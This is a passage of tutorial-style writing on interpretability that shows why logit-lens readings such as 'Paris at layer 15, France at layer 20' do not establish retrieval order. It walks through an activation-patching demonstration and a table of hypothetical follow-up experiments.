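The test also needs more than one text. If each disturbed state returns to the path of its own text, the layers are correcting errors. If the states of different texts all move towards the same point, the layers are losing the information that distinguishes those texts.

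### Rewriting "the city at layer 15, then the country at layer 20"

Suppose a lens first shows "Paris" at layer 15 and "France" at layer 20, and a researcher concludes that "the model retrieves the city at layer 15, then the country at layer 20". This could be true, but the lens results don't establish either retrieval or any link between the two.

In *PatchLens*, a browser tool for teaching interpretability, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) show what patching can add to the logit lens. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens applied to the layer 20 state at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

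Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the state was sufficient to produce "Paris" in that prompt. The lens had ranked the country first, yet the patch changed the city, so the top-ranked word did not reliably indicate what the later layers would use. The state may already have contained the city, or it may have contained just enough to identify the Eiffel Tower, with later layers looking up its location.

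Further experiments could support stronger statements. Only the result in the first row of the table comes from the demonstration, and the others are hypothetical.

| Experiment | Result | What the researcher could write |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the state over "Tower" at layer 20 | The city changes from Rome to Paris | The state is enough to change the city in this prompt |
| Repeat the patch at every layer, asking for the city and then for the country | It stops changing the city after layer 15 and the country after layer 20 | Later layers no longer need this position for the city after layer 15, or for the country after layer 20 |
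| In the Eiffel Tower prompt, replace only the part of the state that encodes "Paris" with the part for "Rome", and ask for the country | The country changes from France to Italy | The model uses the city to find the country |

The second experiment gives the same two layer numbers reported in the original sentence, but they mark the layers after which the model's output no longer depends on the information at that position. The model may have retrieved the city and the country much earlier, and in either order. The third experiment tests whether one lookup uses the other's result. It works only if the researcher can change the city without changing the landmark's identity, since replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum would also change the country to Italy.

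The demonstration alone would support the claim that, in this pair of prompts, the layer-20 state over "Tower" is enough to change the model's answer from Rome to Paris. Repeating the patch with other landmarks and wordings would show how far the claim generalises. The researcher would need the third experiment to justify using the word "then".
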